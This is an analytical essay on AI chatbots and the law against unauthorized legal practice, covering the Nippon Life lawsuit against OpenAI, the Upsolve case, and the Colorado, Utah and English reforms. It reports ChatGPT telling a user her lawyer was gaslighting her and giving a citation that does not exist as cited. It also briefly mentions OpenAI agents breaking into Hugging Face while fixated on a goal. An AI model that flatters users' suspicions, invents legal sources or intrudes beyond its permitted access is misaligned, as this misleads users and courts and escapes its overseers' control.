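The Chicago lawsuit began with a disability claim. Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, whose employees had disability insurance from Nippon Life. (RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* wrongly calls her a former employee of the insurer.) In 2019 she claimed benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life paid until November 2021, then decided she was no longer disabled under the policy. She sued in December 2022 and settled in January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she released it from all claims over the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which means she could not bring it again.

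Apart from the court's rulings, the rest of this account is what Nippon alleges. On January 3, 2025, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents, and that she wanted to challenge it. The lawyer replied four days later that there had been no errors and that the release was final. She uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers, and on January 22 she entered the case on her own behalf and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen it.

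She argued in the motion that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had learned some of the terms only later. The judge denied the motion on February 13, finding that she simply had "second thoughts" about the deal. By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon to it.

Kalish puts the total at more than 60 filings and a subpoena, but the complaint lists 87 documents. In the first case, after the motion to reopen, it lists 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. In the second, it lists 44 motions and similar papers, and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. One document appears on two of these lists and is counted once in the total.

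Nippon infers from their style that ChatGPT wrote all 87 of Dela Torre's filings. Some have scales-of-justice icons beside the headings, as ChatGPT's answers do. One cites a 2013 federal decision, "Carr v. Gateway," which does not exist at the volume and page given. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT gave the same volume, page and year. The match is good evidence that Dela Torre used ChatGPT for that filing, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT wrote the other 86. Law360 found a real *Carr v. Gateway*, an arbitration case that the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2011, so Nippon is not quite right that the case exists only in Dela Torre's papers and in ChatGPT's "mind."

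Nippon sued OpenAI on March 4, 2026, and made three claims.

To prove interference with a contract, Nippon has to show that there was a valid contract, that OpenAI knew about it and intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it, that she broke it as a result, and that Nippon suffered a loss. The contract is the settlement, which Nippon says OpenAI knew about because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT.

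Inducement looks like the weak point in Nippon's case. By Nippon's own account, Dela Torre already wanted to undo the settlement on January 3, days before she first used ChatGPT. Nippon can reply that her lawyer's letter might have ended the matter if ChatGPT had not told her to distrust it. Nippon also relies on *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms forbade. But MDY built its program for that one game, whereas OpenAI did not build ChatGPT to break settlements. Even in *MDY*, the appeals court sent the interference claim back for trial.

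**Abuse of process** means using a legal procedure for an improper purpose, through an act that is not proper in the normal course of a case. Nippon says Dela Torre wanted revenge and OpenAI aided her. Nippon's best example is the subpoena, which demanded surveillance records and private legal communications within five days, in a case closed for a year. Illinois courts generally require more than a weak or spiteful lawsuit, so the ordinary motions may not count. Nippon also never alleges in its complaint that Dela Torre told ChatGPT she wanted revenge, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI knowingly helped her get it.

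Nippon says that OpenAI practiced law without a license, in violation of the Attorney Act, because ChatGPT gave Dela Torre legal research, analysis and advice and drafted her court papers. This claim requires no proof that anyone wanted to harm Nippon. But Nippon is an odd plaintiff, because the rule is supposed to protect the person who gets the advice. That person was Dela Torre, who in a court filing called ChatGPT a tool "designed to help individuals like me." The Act also provides for complaints in Illinois state courts, but Nippon sued in federal court, citing a 2003 appeals decision that federal judges can discipline nonlawyers who practice before them.

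Nippon is seeking $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asks the court to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practicing law in Illinois. The last request matters most to people outside the case. If the court granted it and read "practicing law" as broadly as the 1933 definition, ChatGPT could no longer draft an answer for any tenant in the state.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ, its motion describes ChatGPT as "a helpful tool and research aid" that is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI argues that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use such a tool, and that the judge in her cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were proper. It adds that users agree not to treat the answers as a substitute for professional advice. On the other two claims, interference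 and aiding an abuse, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot have the required knowledge or intent because it only predicts likely words.

Nippon answered that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. According to Kalish, Nippon argues that a company is responsible for the tools it makes, that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that it knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon cites work by Stanford legal scholars, who found that AI agents show signs the law usually associates with intent, such as persisting and changing strategy without human correction. OpenAI replied that persistence is not enough to show intent, and that the question is whether the system desired the result.

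Nippon then pointed to OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. This description makes it harder for OpenAI to maintain that its models merely predict words in every setting. But it is weak evidence that ChatGPT intended Dela Torre to break a contract, and even weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI did. Monitoring for misuse in general is also very different from knowing about Dela Torre's settlement in Illinois.

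The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

### The statute Nippon did not use

Kalish finds it strange that Nippon relied on the statute for unlicensed individuals rather than the one for companies, the Illinois Code's *Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act* (2005). Nippon could have used the latter to avoid the argument about whether ChatGPT is a person, since OpenAI is plainly a corporation.

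The complaint does not say why it relies on the Attorney Act rather than the corporate act, but the remedies suggest a reason. Under the 2005 version of the corporate act, a violation by a corporation is a petty offense with a fine of at most $500, and the act does not mention damages. The Attorney Act allows actual damages and orders to stop. The corporate act also exempts nonprofit corporations. One of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit. The exemption would not cover the other, OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and runs ChatGPT for profit.

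The choice may matter less than Kalish suggests. Illinois law generally allows the word "person" in a statute to include companies, so the judge could apply the Attorney Act to OpenAI without deciding what ChatGPT is.

### Tool, adviser or label

Someone can be liable for unauthorized practice through software just as in person, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Can Software Be a Bankruptcy Petition Preparer*. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is only a tool has some force, since people who represent themselves may use law books, search engines and word processors, and nobody accuses the makers of practicing law. But Frankfort and LegalZoom also sold tools to people who were doing their own legal work, and this did not protect them. The judges in those cases looked at who made the legal choices. A program that fills in the defense a tenant has chosen leaves that choice to her,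 but one that picks the defense when she asks what to write is doing work that people pay lawyers for.

People need a license to give legal advice, but they need a pilot's license only to fly a plane, not to explain how. A comparison by Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, doesn't quite work for this reason. He asked in Law360 whether AI companies would next have to stop their products from explaining how to fly a plane.

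OpenAI can consistently praise ChatGPT's legal help while calling it a word predictor, though Kalish accuses the company of wanting to "have its cake and eat it too." A legal textbook is also useful without intending anything. Lack of intent is a strong defense to interference and abuse of process, which depend on what someone knew and wanted, but a weak defense to unlicensed practice, which depends mostly on what someone did. OpenAI could well win on the first two claims and lose on the third.

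A related argument is that nobody practices law when no human is involved. Blackman (2012), in *When does software engage in the unauthorized practice of law?*, describes *Reynoso* as a finding that the software practiced law. But the judges held the company responsible, so they did not need to decide whether a program can practice law. OpenAI can still point out that someone at Frankfort decided how the program would choose exemptions, while nobody at OpenAI decided what to tell Dela Torre. But OpenAI trained the model, offered it to the public and allowed it to answer legal questions, and a court may find that sufficient.

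If only human involvement counted as practicing law, a company could also escape the rules by removing the people who catch errors. LegalZoom's employees checked customers' answers for mistakes, and that made the service look more like a law office.

The claim that personalized output is advice, whatever the company calls it, fits the American software cases best. On that view, OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025, which according to Nippon forbids users to get tailored legal advice from ChatGPT, would matter little if ChatGPT still gives such advice. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) similarly argues that the line between information and unauthorized practice depends on what a system is built to do, not on disclaimers or accuracy. Labels matter where a legislature has said so, as in Texas. They can also help show that a company did not hold itself out as a lawyer. Frankfort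 did hold itself out that way, which was one of the facts against it.

But personalization is a matter of degree. A calculator that turns the date a tenant got her papers into a filing deadline applies the law to her facts, and so does a website that asks for her city and shows the local rent rules. Few people would want to ban either, but a strict reading of the test covers both. Telling a tenant that defenses exist is still different from telling her which one to raise, so the National Center for State Courts goes too far when it concludes that the distinction between legal information and legal advice "simply no longer makes sense." But the distinction is a poor basis for deciding which products to ban, since the more specific answer is often the one she needs.

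A ban would also be hard to enforce. In *AI, UPL, & A2J*, Glesner Fines (2025) expects rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) to do little to limit the technology, because so many groups develop it. Even if Nippon won its order against OpenAI, an Illinois tenant could still ask another company's chatbot the same question or run a free model on her own laptop.

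## How the ban is being narrowed in the United States

The ban on unlicensed practice has scared off some small providers of legal help. Colin Rule, who runs the dispute-resolution company ODR.com, left one state's market as soon as the state bar sent him a warning letter, as Butler reports in *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (2026). Reformers are trying to narrow the ban with constitutional lawsuits, promises not to prosecute, supervised trials and new definitions of legal practice. So far these efforts have produced little evidence on whether AI legal advice leaves people better off.

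### Upsolve v. James

Debt collectors bring about a quarter of the lawsuits in New York's state courts. In 70 to 90 percent of these cases, the defendant never responds and loses by default, according to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The state offers a one-page answer form with checkboxes, but some of them use terms few debtors know, such as "laches" (unreasonable delay in suing).

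Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to tell people sued over debts whether to respond, which boxes to check on the form, and where to file it. One volunteer would be John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose community often asks him for this kind of help. The volunteers would charge nothing, keep to a training guide that outside experts have reviewed, and follow lawyers' rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Upsolve and the state's attorney general agree that this would be unauthorized practice of law in New York, so Upsolve sued the attorney general in January 2022, before starting the program, and argued that the First Amendment protects the advice as free speech.

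A state has more difficulty defending a law that restricts speech because of its topic or message. Judges apply strict scrutiny to such laws, and few pass. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If the law is neutral about content, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

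New York could, for example, require a short course on debt cases instead of a law degree. A workable alternative like this is usually enough to defeat a law under strict scrutiny, but not under intermediate scrutiny, where the state may choose a stricter rule than it needs.

In May 2022, Judge Paul Crotty applied strict scrutiny and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the attorney general from enforcing the rules against Upsolve's program. The Second Circuit canceled the injunction in September 2025. It agreed that the rules restrict speech, rejecting the attorney general's argument that they regulate the work of applying law to a client's facts, which happens before anyone speaks. The judges reasoned that the state would presumably not act against volunteers who worked out advice but never gave it. But they found the rules neutral about content, because the rules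 cover advice to creditors as well as debtors and leave everyone free to discuss the law in public.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal in March 2026 and gave no reason, according to Hickey's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*. Such a refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing it. The same month, Judge Lewis Kaplan applied intermediate scrutiny and dismissed the case.

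The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) quotes Kaplan's ruling at length. Kaplan accepted that New York could have settled for targeted training, but held that the choice belongs to the legislature. He called Upsolve's assurance that its volunteers would give good advice "beside the point," because the state may consider everyone who might want to advise people facing lawsuits. He also noted that the volunteers could qualify for an exemption after two semesters of law school if they worked in an approved program run by lawyers.

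Upsolve has appealed again, with support from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato argues that the rules do depend on content, because a volunteer may explain how to manage a debt but commits a crime by explaining its legal consequences. This is a serious argument because the Supreme Court treats laws that single out a topic as content-based. The Second Circuit's view is that the rules depend on whether the speech is meant to advise a particular client.

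A state can still lose under intermediate scrutiny. In August 2025, the Seventh Circuit found in *Richwine v. Matuszak* that a different licensing law failed that test. The Seventh Circuit covers Illinois, where Nippon Life is suing OpenAI.

After the Second Circuit's ruling, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* for a counselor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services* (Markovich, 2026) takes the vote as a sign that licensing rules may no longer be able to restrict speech as they have. The decision supports Upsolve's argument that professional advice is speech, but Upsolve had already won that point. Colorado's law favored one viewpoint because it let counselors affirm a young client's gender identity but not try to change it, while New York's rules apply whatever the adviser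 recommends. *Chiles* therefore doesn't clearly require strict scrutiny of New York's rules, though the Second Circuit will probably have to consider the decision in the new appeal.

### Whether a win for Upsolve would cover software

A win for Upsolve might not help a chatbot company. Upsolve is challenging the rules only as they apply to its own program, in which trained volunteers explain a form but don't draft anything. The Second Circuit left open whether a ban on drafting court papers restricts speech or conduct, and many users want a chatbot to draft those papers.

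Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's speech. In the Nippon case, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT only predicts likely words, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the answers express the company's own views. A company might do better to argue that users have a right to receive information, whatever produces it.

If Upsolve loses, chatbot companies could still argue that their case is different. Kaplan relied partly on New York restricting individual advice rather than banning it, since anyone willing to meet the requirements can get a license. Software can't attend law school or pass a character review, so the same rule amounts to a ban for a chatbot working without a lawyer.

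Kaplan also wrote that Upsolve may post its training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defense. A debtor could then paste the guide into a chatbot and ask which boxes to check. The debtor would get roughly the advice New York forbids the pastor to give, but from a chatbot that lacks the pastor's training and duty of confidentiality.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had more success by asking South Carolina's Supreme Court for permission. In early 2024, the court let it train volunteers to advise tenants facing eviction. According to Hickey, the permission lasts three years, lawyers periodically review each volunteer's work, and the NAACP must share data on successes and failures. Upsolve's volunteers had no lawyers supervising them. An AI company could offer the same safeguards as the NAACP, but would need to request permission separately in each state.

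### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

A regulator can narrow the ban without changing the law by announcing which violations it will not pursue. In September 2025, Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the licensing rules for the state's Supreme Court, became the first US regulator to adopt a general policy of this kind. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rules Governing Unauthorized Practice of Law Proceedings* (2022) give it some basis for doing so, because their stated aims include both protecting people from incompetent help and offering access to justice at a reasonable cost by letting nonlawyers do limited legal work.

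The conditions appear in a draft report published with the agenda of the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), which studied Colorado's approach:

- The service has lawyer supervision or quality-assurance oversight.
- The provider clearly discloses that it is not a licensed lawyer.
- The provider is open about its privacy and confidentiality practices.
- Users acknowledge the nature and limits of the service.
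- There is no evidence of misconduct, such as misleading claims or harm to customers.

Jessica Yates, who heads the Colorado office, told the Utah group that providers must also take reasonable steps to limit errors and must not act as the user's representative. The policy is a three-year pilot. It excludes matters involving incarceration, juvenile detention, safety or custodial decisions, so a tool for tenants or debtors could qualify.

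*Scaling Justice* (Markovich, 2025) describes the policy as putting "a lawyer in the loop." The listed conditions don't require a lawyer to approve each answer before the user sees it, a requirement that would make a free service very hard to run. It might be enough for a lawyer to test the tool and review samples of its answers. General-purpose chatbots probably don't meet the conditions, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as a legal service under a lawyer's supervision. But failing to meet them only leaves OpenAI without the policy's promise, and regulators have rarely acted against such companies.

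*Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) recommends the approach to other states but acknowledges that the promise has large gaps. The conduct remains illegal, so the policy isn't a safe harbor. A company can't use it as a defense if a customer or competitor sues, and the office can withdraw it without going through the legislature. It also doesn't bind later regulators or other enforcement bodies. Colorado enforces its ban only through civil cases, but most states also treat unlicensed practice as a crime, so a similar promise there would offer little protection unless prosecutors joined it.

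Users may get more tools to choose from, and they keep any existing right to sue, but they have no assurance that a tool works because nobody has to approve it first. In *Understanding Unauthorized Practice of Law (“UPL”) Issues* (September 2026), the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel still warns that AI companies offering drafting help or legal options "could be engaged in the unauthorized practice of law" and tells the public not to rely exclusively on such services.

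The policy also produces little data, because providers don't have to report anything. Bednarz and colleagues count this among the tradeoffs of a policy that is cheap to run and covers every qualifying provider automatically. Colorado will therefore learn about harm mainly from complaints, voluntary reports and outside research.

### Utah's sandbox

Utah's Supreme Court tried to get the data by opening a regulatory sandbox in August 2020, which lets approved providers operate under relaxed rules while a regulator watches for harm. The court extended the pilot from two years to seven, so it runs until 2027. In a webinar that Butler describes, Nathanael Player, who directs the Utah courts' self-help center, said the question was whether a service is better than "the absolute nothing" people have now.

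Companies applied to a small office, which assessed the risk of each service and recommended whether the court should authorize it. The office sorted providers into three levels, mostly by how far they departed from ordinary law practice. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah’s Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, give the totals up to January 2024:

| Innovation level | Typical service | Authorized providers | Services delivered |
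|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lawyers working under new kinds of ownership | 37 | 32,316 |
| Moderate | Software or nonlawyers, with some lawyer involvement | 14 | 43,900 |
| High | Little or no lawyer involvement | 0 | 0 |

One high-innovation provider won approval but withdrew without serving anyone. The sandbox therefore has no data on the kind of service that most resembles a chatbot working alone.

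Providers had to report how many services they delivered, whether a lawyer, a nonlawyer or software had provided them, and what complaints customers had made. How often they had to report depended on their level. Many providers found the reporting rules unclear and complained of long waits for approval.

Three of the approved providers used software for part of their legal work, according to the Utah Supreme Court group's draft. 1Law handled personal injury and other cases, Superlegal reviewed contracts, and Rasa Legal helped people clear criminal records. The National Center for State Courts found that none had put advanced generative AI into service as of August 2025. Capable chatbots then became available to the public without approval. SixFifty, a legal software company that had applied to join the sandbox early on, now works entirely outside it and relies on disclaimers.

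Utah's sandbox has shrunk a great deal. It temporarily stopped taking applications in 2023, and the court later adopted stricter criteria, including a requirement that providers reach people the legal market serves poorly. In March 2025, nearly 30 providers were reportedly considering leaving. A feedback form from the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation lists only seven organizations, and one of them, Rasa Legal, has since left.

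Supervision also took more work than Utah had planned for. The office usually had two full-time employees and a volunteer board that met monthly, and neither had access to outside technology experts. By comparison, a separate AI office in Utah's commerce department has five employees and has supervised three companies since 2024. The Utah group advises other states to hire more people and design the data collection before the first company starts. Proposed sandboxes specifically for technology-based and AI services in Washington and Minnesota could test that advice.

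### What a low complaint rate can prove

Supporters of the sandbox point to its low complaint rate. Early on, customers made about one complaint per 1,000 services and one harm-related complaint per 1,500, according to IAALS's *Data from Utah’s Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm*. By June 2022 there had been 11 complaints, or one per 2,123 services, according to Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022). Six of them, or one per 3,892 services, concerned possible harm, and the others were about things like a provider's tone.

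IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, evaluates Utah's sandbox but isn't neutral, because it published the model on which Utah largely based the sandbox. The early headline finding is also overstated, because it rests on two harm-related complaints among about 3,000 services.

The larger problem is that people complain only about mistakes they notice. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three kinds of harm: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unneeded service. The second can go unnoticed, because someone who missed a defense after bad advice may never learn that the defense existed.

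The expected number of harm complaints is *N × h × d × c*, where:

- *N* is the number of services.
- *h* is the share that harm the customer.
- *d* is the share of harmed customers who notice.
- *c* is the share of those who complain.

Utah's figures imply about 23,350 services by June 2022. If every harmed customer noticed and complained, six complaints would mean six services caused harm, or 0.03 percent. But suppose 5 percent of the services, about 1,168, harmed the customer. If one in ten harmed customers noticed, and one in twenty of those complained, the office would still have received about six complaints. Six complaints are therefore consistent with harm rates about 200 times apart.

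Complaints are still useful for finding harm that customers can see. If a company had taken people's money and delivered nothing, many would probably have complained. A sudden cluster of complaints about one provider would also be a good reason to investigate it.

To find hidden mistakes, a regulator could have independent lawyers check a random sample of the advice. If they checked 300 conversations and found no harmful errors, the regulator could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of harmful errors was below 1 percent, because at a rate of 1 percent a sample that size would have only about a 5 percent chance of containing none (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This assumes the reviewers catch every error, and they would need the user's documents to spot missing facts.

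Even a reliable error rate would not show whether the sandbox did better or worse than ordinary lawyers because, as the Utah Supreme Court group notes, no similar reporting system exists for traditional legal services. The group also warns against using complaint data as the only measure, and its caution seems right. The data show no sign of widespread visible harm from services that mostly involved lawyers, but they provide very little evidence about chatbots.

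### Rewriting the definition

Changing the law gives companies more certainty than a regulator's promise does. In 2025, the National Center for State Courts set out three ways to do this, with model wording. A state could exempt AI legal tools that meet certain conditions, exempt tools that a sandbox or an independent certifier has approved, or limit the ban to people who falsely present themselves as lawyers.

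Some states already have exemptions for software. North Carolina passed one after a long dispute with LegalZoom, and Texas passed its own in 1999. The Utah group drafted another in August 2026 and wants to put it out for public comment. (It calls the Texas law recent, which is wrong.) The conditions differ considerably:

| Exemption | Warning to users | Registration | Checks on quality | May the company limit its liability? |
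|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, document websites | Yes | Yearly | A lawyer reviews every template | No |
| Texas, software and books | Yes | No | None | Not addressed |
| Utah draft, technology-based tools | Yes | No | Still undecided | Leaves customers' other remedies alone |
| National Center's first option, AI legal tools | Yes | Yearly | Regular testing, by lawyers or another documented method | No |

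North Carolina's law protects customers well but doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can review every answer a chatbot might write the way a lawyer can review every sentence of a blank will. The National Center adapted the North Carolina model by replacing template review with testing and adding data security, a way for users to report errors, and audits by the regulator.

The National Center's first option doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, even when people use them for legal problems. OpenAI would not have to register ChatGPT or test its legal answers, but it would get no exemption from the ban either. A small company that built a careful eviction tool would have to meet the new standards, while the chatbot that many more tenants use would remain in its current uncertain position. The option would therefore miss much of the legal advice people get, though it may be a sensible first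 step, since a state can hardly require an all-purpose product to register for every subject it discusses.

Utah's draft would cover general-purpose chatbots that display conspicuous notices. The notices would have to state that the tool is not a lawyer and doesn't provide the same service as one, that it can make mistakes, and that users' conversations are not confidential and could appear in court. The group hasn't decided whether to also require a lawyer's involvement.

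A notice costs little to provide and may keep some people from mistaking a chatbot for a lawyer, but it probably won't get them to check the answer. In the British experiments by Schneiders and colleagues, people who knew which answers came from ChatGPT were about as willing to act on those as on the lawyers' answers. A general warning also doesn't show a tenant which part of an answer is wrong.

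The National Center's third option resembles Alaska's current rule, which lets unlicensed people give legal advice, even for money, as long as they don't claim to be attorneys. Under such a rule, a company could offer almost any chatbot it didn't advertise as a lawyer. Of the three options, this one gives users the most choice and the least protection in advance. Comparing outcomes in Alaska with those in Georgia, which bans nearly all unlicensed legal help, would be a good test of the rule, though the two states differ in many other ways.

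Lawyers in other states are discussing similar changes. Lucian Pera, an expert on legal ethics, told the Utah group in May 2026 about reform efforts in Tennessee and a New York City Bar draft that proposes a narrow exemption modeled on the Texas law. New York's legislature, meanwhile, has been considering a bill that would restrict chatbots' professional advice. If each state adopts its own conditions, a company that wants to serve the whole country could still face different rules in each state.

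### Consumer protection in place of a license

Markovich, who heads a trade group for companies that make legal tools, wants states to stop applying the practice ban to software altogether. Markovich's 2026 proposal would keep the ban for people who represent others in court. Makers of legal software would instead answer for fraud, negligence and false advertising, as other companies do. Regulators would ask whether a product misled or harmed its users, regardless of whether it "practiced law."

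When the Federal Trade Commission settled with the legal chatbot company DoNotPay in 2024, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson similarly doubted that strict enforcement of the lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company sold an accurate legal tool or honestly advertised a weaker one.

Under this approach, the quality of the advice would matter. The practice ban can discourage the features that make a tool useful. According to Bednarz and colleagues, use of a Los Angeles court's traffic ticket assistant more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up each user's ticket and show the options for that case. A family law chatbot that couldn't see the facts of a user's case was only 60 percent accurate, too unreliable to release. Both examples suggest that tools are more useful when they work from a person's own facts, but doing so comes close to the usual definition of legal advice.

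The case for keeping a license requirement is that it can prevent harm, while a tenant can sue an adviser only after being harmed, and may not be able to afford to. Kaplan thought the risks were close to their highest when the person being advised is already facing a lawsuit. An adviser might be incompetent, have a conflict of interest or encourage the client to mislead the court.

Support for licensing also comes from outside the private bar. Civil legal services organizations and consumer law experts backed New York in the Upsolve appeal, while the NAACP backed Upsolve. These groups work with the people whom both sides say they want to protect.

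Still, a license is a poor fit for software. A bar exam doesn't test whether a chatbot asks a tenant how she received her papers. Regular testing on realistic cases, as in the National Center's first option, would check that more directly. Testing also makes sense because a chatbot could give the wrong deadline to thousands of tenants before anyone noticed, whereas a bad human adviser might give it to a dozen. Testing could catch the mistake before release, and one correction could then fix it for everyone.

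In the 2025 article, Markovich and Sonja Ebron, whose company Courtroom5 sells a legal tool, argue that regulators should have to show with data that legal technology causes harm before they restrict it. This is a fair demand when people would otherwise get no help, because a needless restriction also hurts them. But the companies hold most of the evidence, which is their users' conversations, and the article doesn't propose making them share it. If regulators must prove harm, they will need a random sample of those conversations, with names removed, and they will need court records to learn what happened next.

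## England and Wales: open advice and a licensed AI law firm

In England and Wales, anyone can give most kinds of legal advice, paid or unpaid, and only a short list of activities requires authorization. A neighbor can charge tenants to tell them which defenses to raise, which is illegal in most US states. A chatbot can therefore advise people without a license, but a company that wants its software to run court cases for customers has to become a law firm, as Garfield.Law did in 2025.

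### The six reserved activities

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorized people and firms, according to Legal Futures' *Case for review of reserved activities is growing, says new LSB chief*:

- advocacy, or speaking for someone in court
- litigation, or starting and running someone's court case
- conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property
- probate, which concerns the estates of people who have died
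- notarial work, such as certifying documents for use abroad
- administering oaths, for example when someone swears that a written statement is true

Separate laws restrict a few kinds of advice, such as immigration advice. Nearly everything else is open to anyone.

Suppose a customer in Leeds owes a decorator £800 for painting an apartment, and the decorator asks a chatbot for help.

| What the chatbot does | Does the company need authorization? |
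|---|---|
| Tells him whether the customer has to pay | No |
| Drafts a letter demanding payment | No |
| Drafts the court claim, which he checks and files | Probably not, because he is running his own case |
| Files the claim and deals with the court for him | Yes |
| Argues for him at the hearing | Generally yes |

The High Court confirmed in *Baxter v Doble* (2023) that work done before a claim starts is not litigation. Whether the helper acts for someone matters much more than how closely the advice fits that person's facts. A chatbot's advice to a tenant about which defense to raise may count as practicing law in Illinois, but it is unreserved work in England.

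### What users of unregulated advice go without

Clients of a regulated law firm can complain to the firm, which should give a final answer within eight weeks. If they are still unhappy, they can go to the Legal Ombudsman, an independent body that handles complaints about lawyers (Legal Choices, *Complaining to your legal adviser*). The firm must also carry insurance, so there is usually money to compensate clients for a serious mistake.

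Clients of unregulated providers can't use the Legal Ombudsman, and no legal regulator will discipline the provider, according to the New Law Journal. The journal describes research on businesses such as will writers, which were generally cheaper than regulated firms but left more clients dissatisfied. Some had made errors in documents or charged unexpected costs. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* warns of a similar gap for users of AI tools. The Board, which oversees the legal regulators, says consumer and data protection law may apply in theory but was not designed for AI-generated legal advice.

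Contend, a British legal chatbot, is one such unregulated service. The government seems comfortable with this arrangement. In late November 2026, it named four companies as examples of AI improving access to justice, and three of them, including Contend, were unregulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*).

### From an invoice to a court claim

Garfield.Law helps people and businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most law firms, authorized the firm in May 2025 after an eight-month process. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how a claim proceeds.

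The decorator uploads his invoice and any written contract. Garfield checks for problems, such as whether the debt is too old to sue over, and tells him whether he has a claim. If the customer is a company, Garfield also checks public records to see whether the company can pay.

He can then send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal demand, called a letter before action, for £7.50. Garfield makes sure it has the information it needs and asks him to review the facts before the letter goes out. The letter tells the customer that it comes from an AI system. If she replies, Garfield asks him about her reasons and drafts a response.

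If she still doesn't pay, Garfield prepares the claim form and the particulars of claim, which set out what happened and what she owes. These cost £50 at launch, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access*. Garfield can ask for a default judgment if she never responds. If she defends the claim, it can draft a reply, witness statements and the bundle of documents for trial, but it can't speak at the hearing.

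Garfield combines a language model with an expert system, a program that follows fixed rules. Young said in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) that the expert system has overall control. This control helps with missing facts because the program can require an answer before it moves on.

### What the regulator required

Before authorizing Garfield, the SRA sought assurance that the firm could check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The client must approve every step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The system is not allowed to propose case law, because language models often get it wrong.

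That last restriction probably does clients little harm, because a dispute over an unpaid invoice usually depends on what the two sides agreed and whether one of them did the work. The restriction prevents invented cases but doesn't address weak or incomplete facts.

A television test with one case and one assessor suggests that these can still be a problem. *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, from Legal Futures, recounts how Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder whose customer owed him £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 with tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know who had written which, preferred the trainee's version because it contained more information, and said a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The builder said he would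 still choose the AI because of the price.

Client approval is also a limited safeguard. The decorator can tell whether the dates in a letter are right, but not whether it leaves out something the court will need, which makes the solicitor's check important. At first Young read every document himself, and he planned to check only a sample, chosen by risk, later on. In April 2026 he told Thomas that a lawyer still checked documents written by the language model but rarely changed anything, and that a human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit."

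Few corrections could mean that the documents are good, or that the checker has stopped reading closely. Young has not published figures that would show which, and he has a financial interest in needing fewer lawyers. Research on other systems does not help much either. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in UK civil, family and administrative justice and found no evaluation that tested whether human oversight works in a system already in use.

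### Results so far

Clients had started more than 600 claims through Garfield by mid-2026, and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. That is roughly £830 per claim started. The figures come from the firm, and "resolved" could include claims that ended without full payment. No figures on complaints or errors seem to be public.

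Young says that 70 to 80 percent of letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution, and that many other law firms see the same. If so, Garfield helps mainly by making the letter cheap enough to send over a small debt. Young's brother-in-law, a plumber, used to write off such debts.

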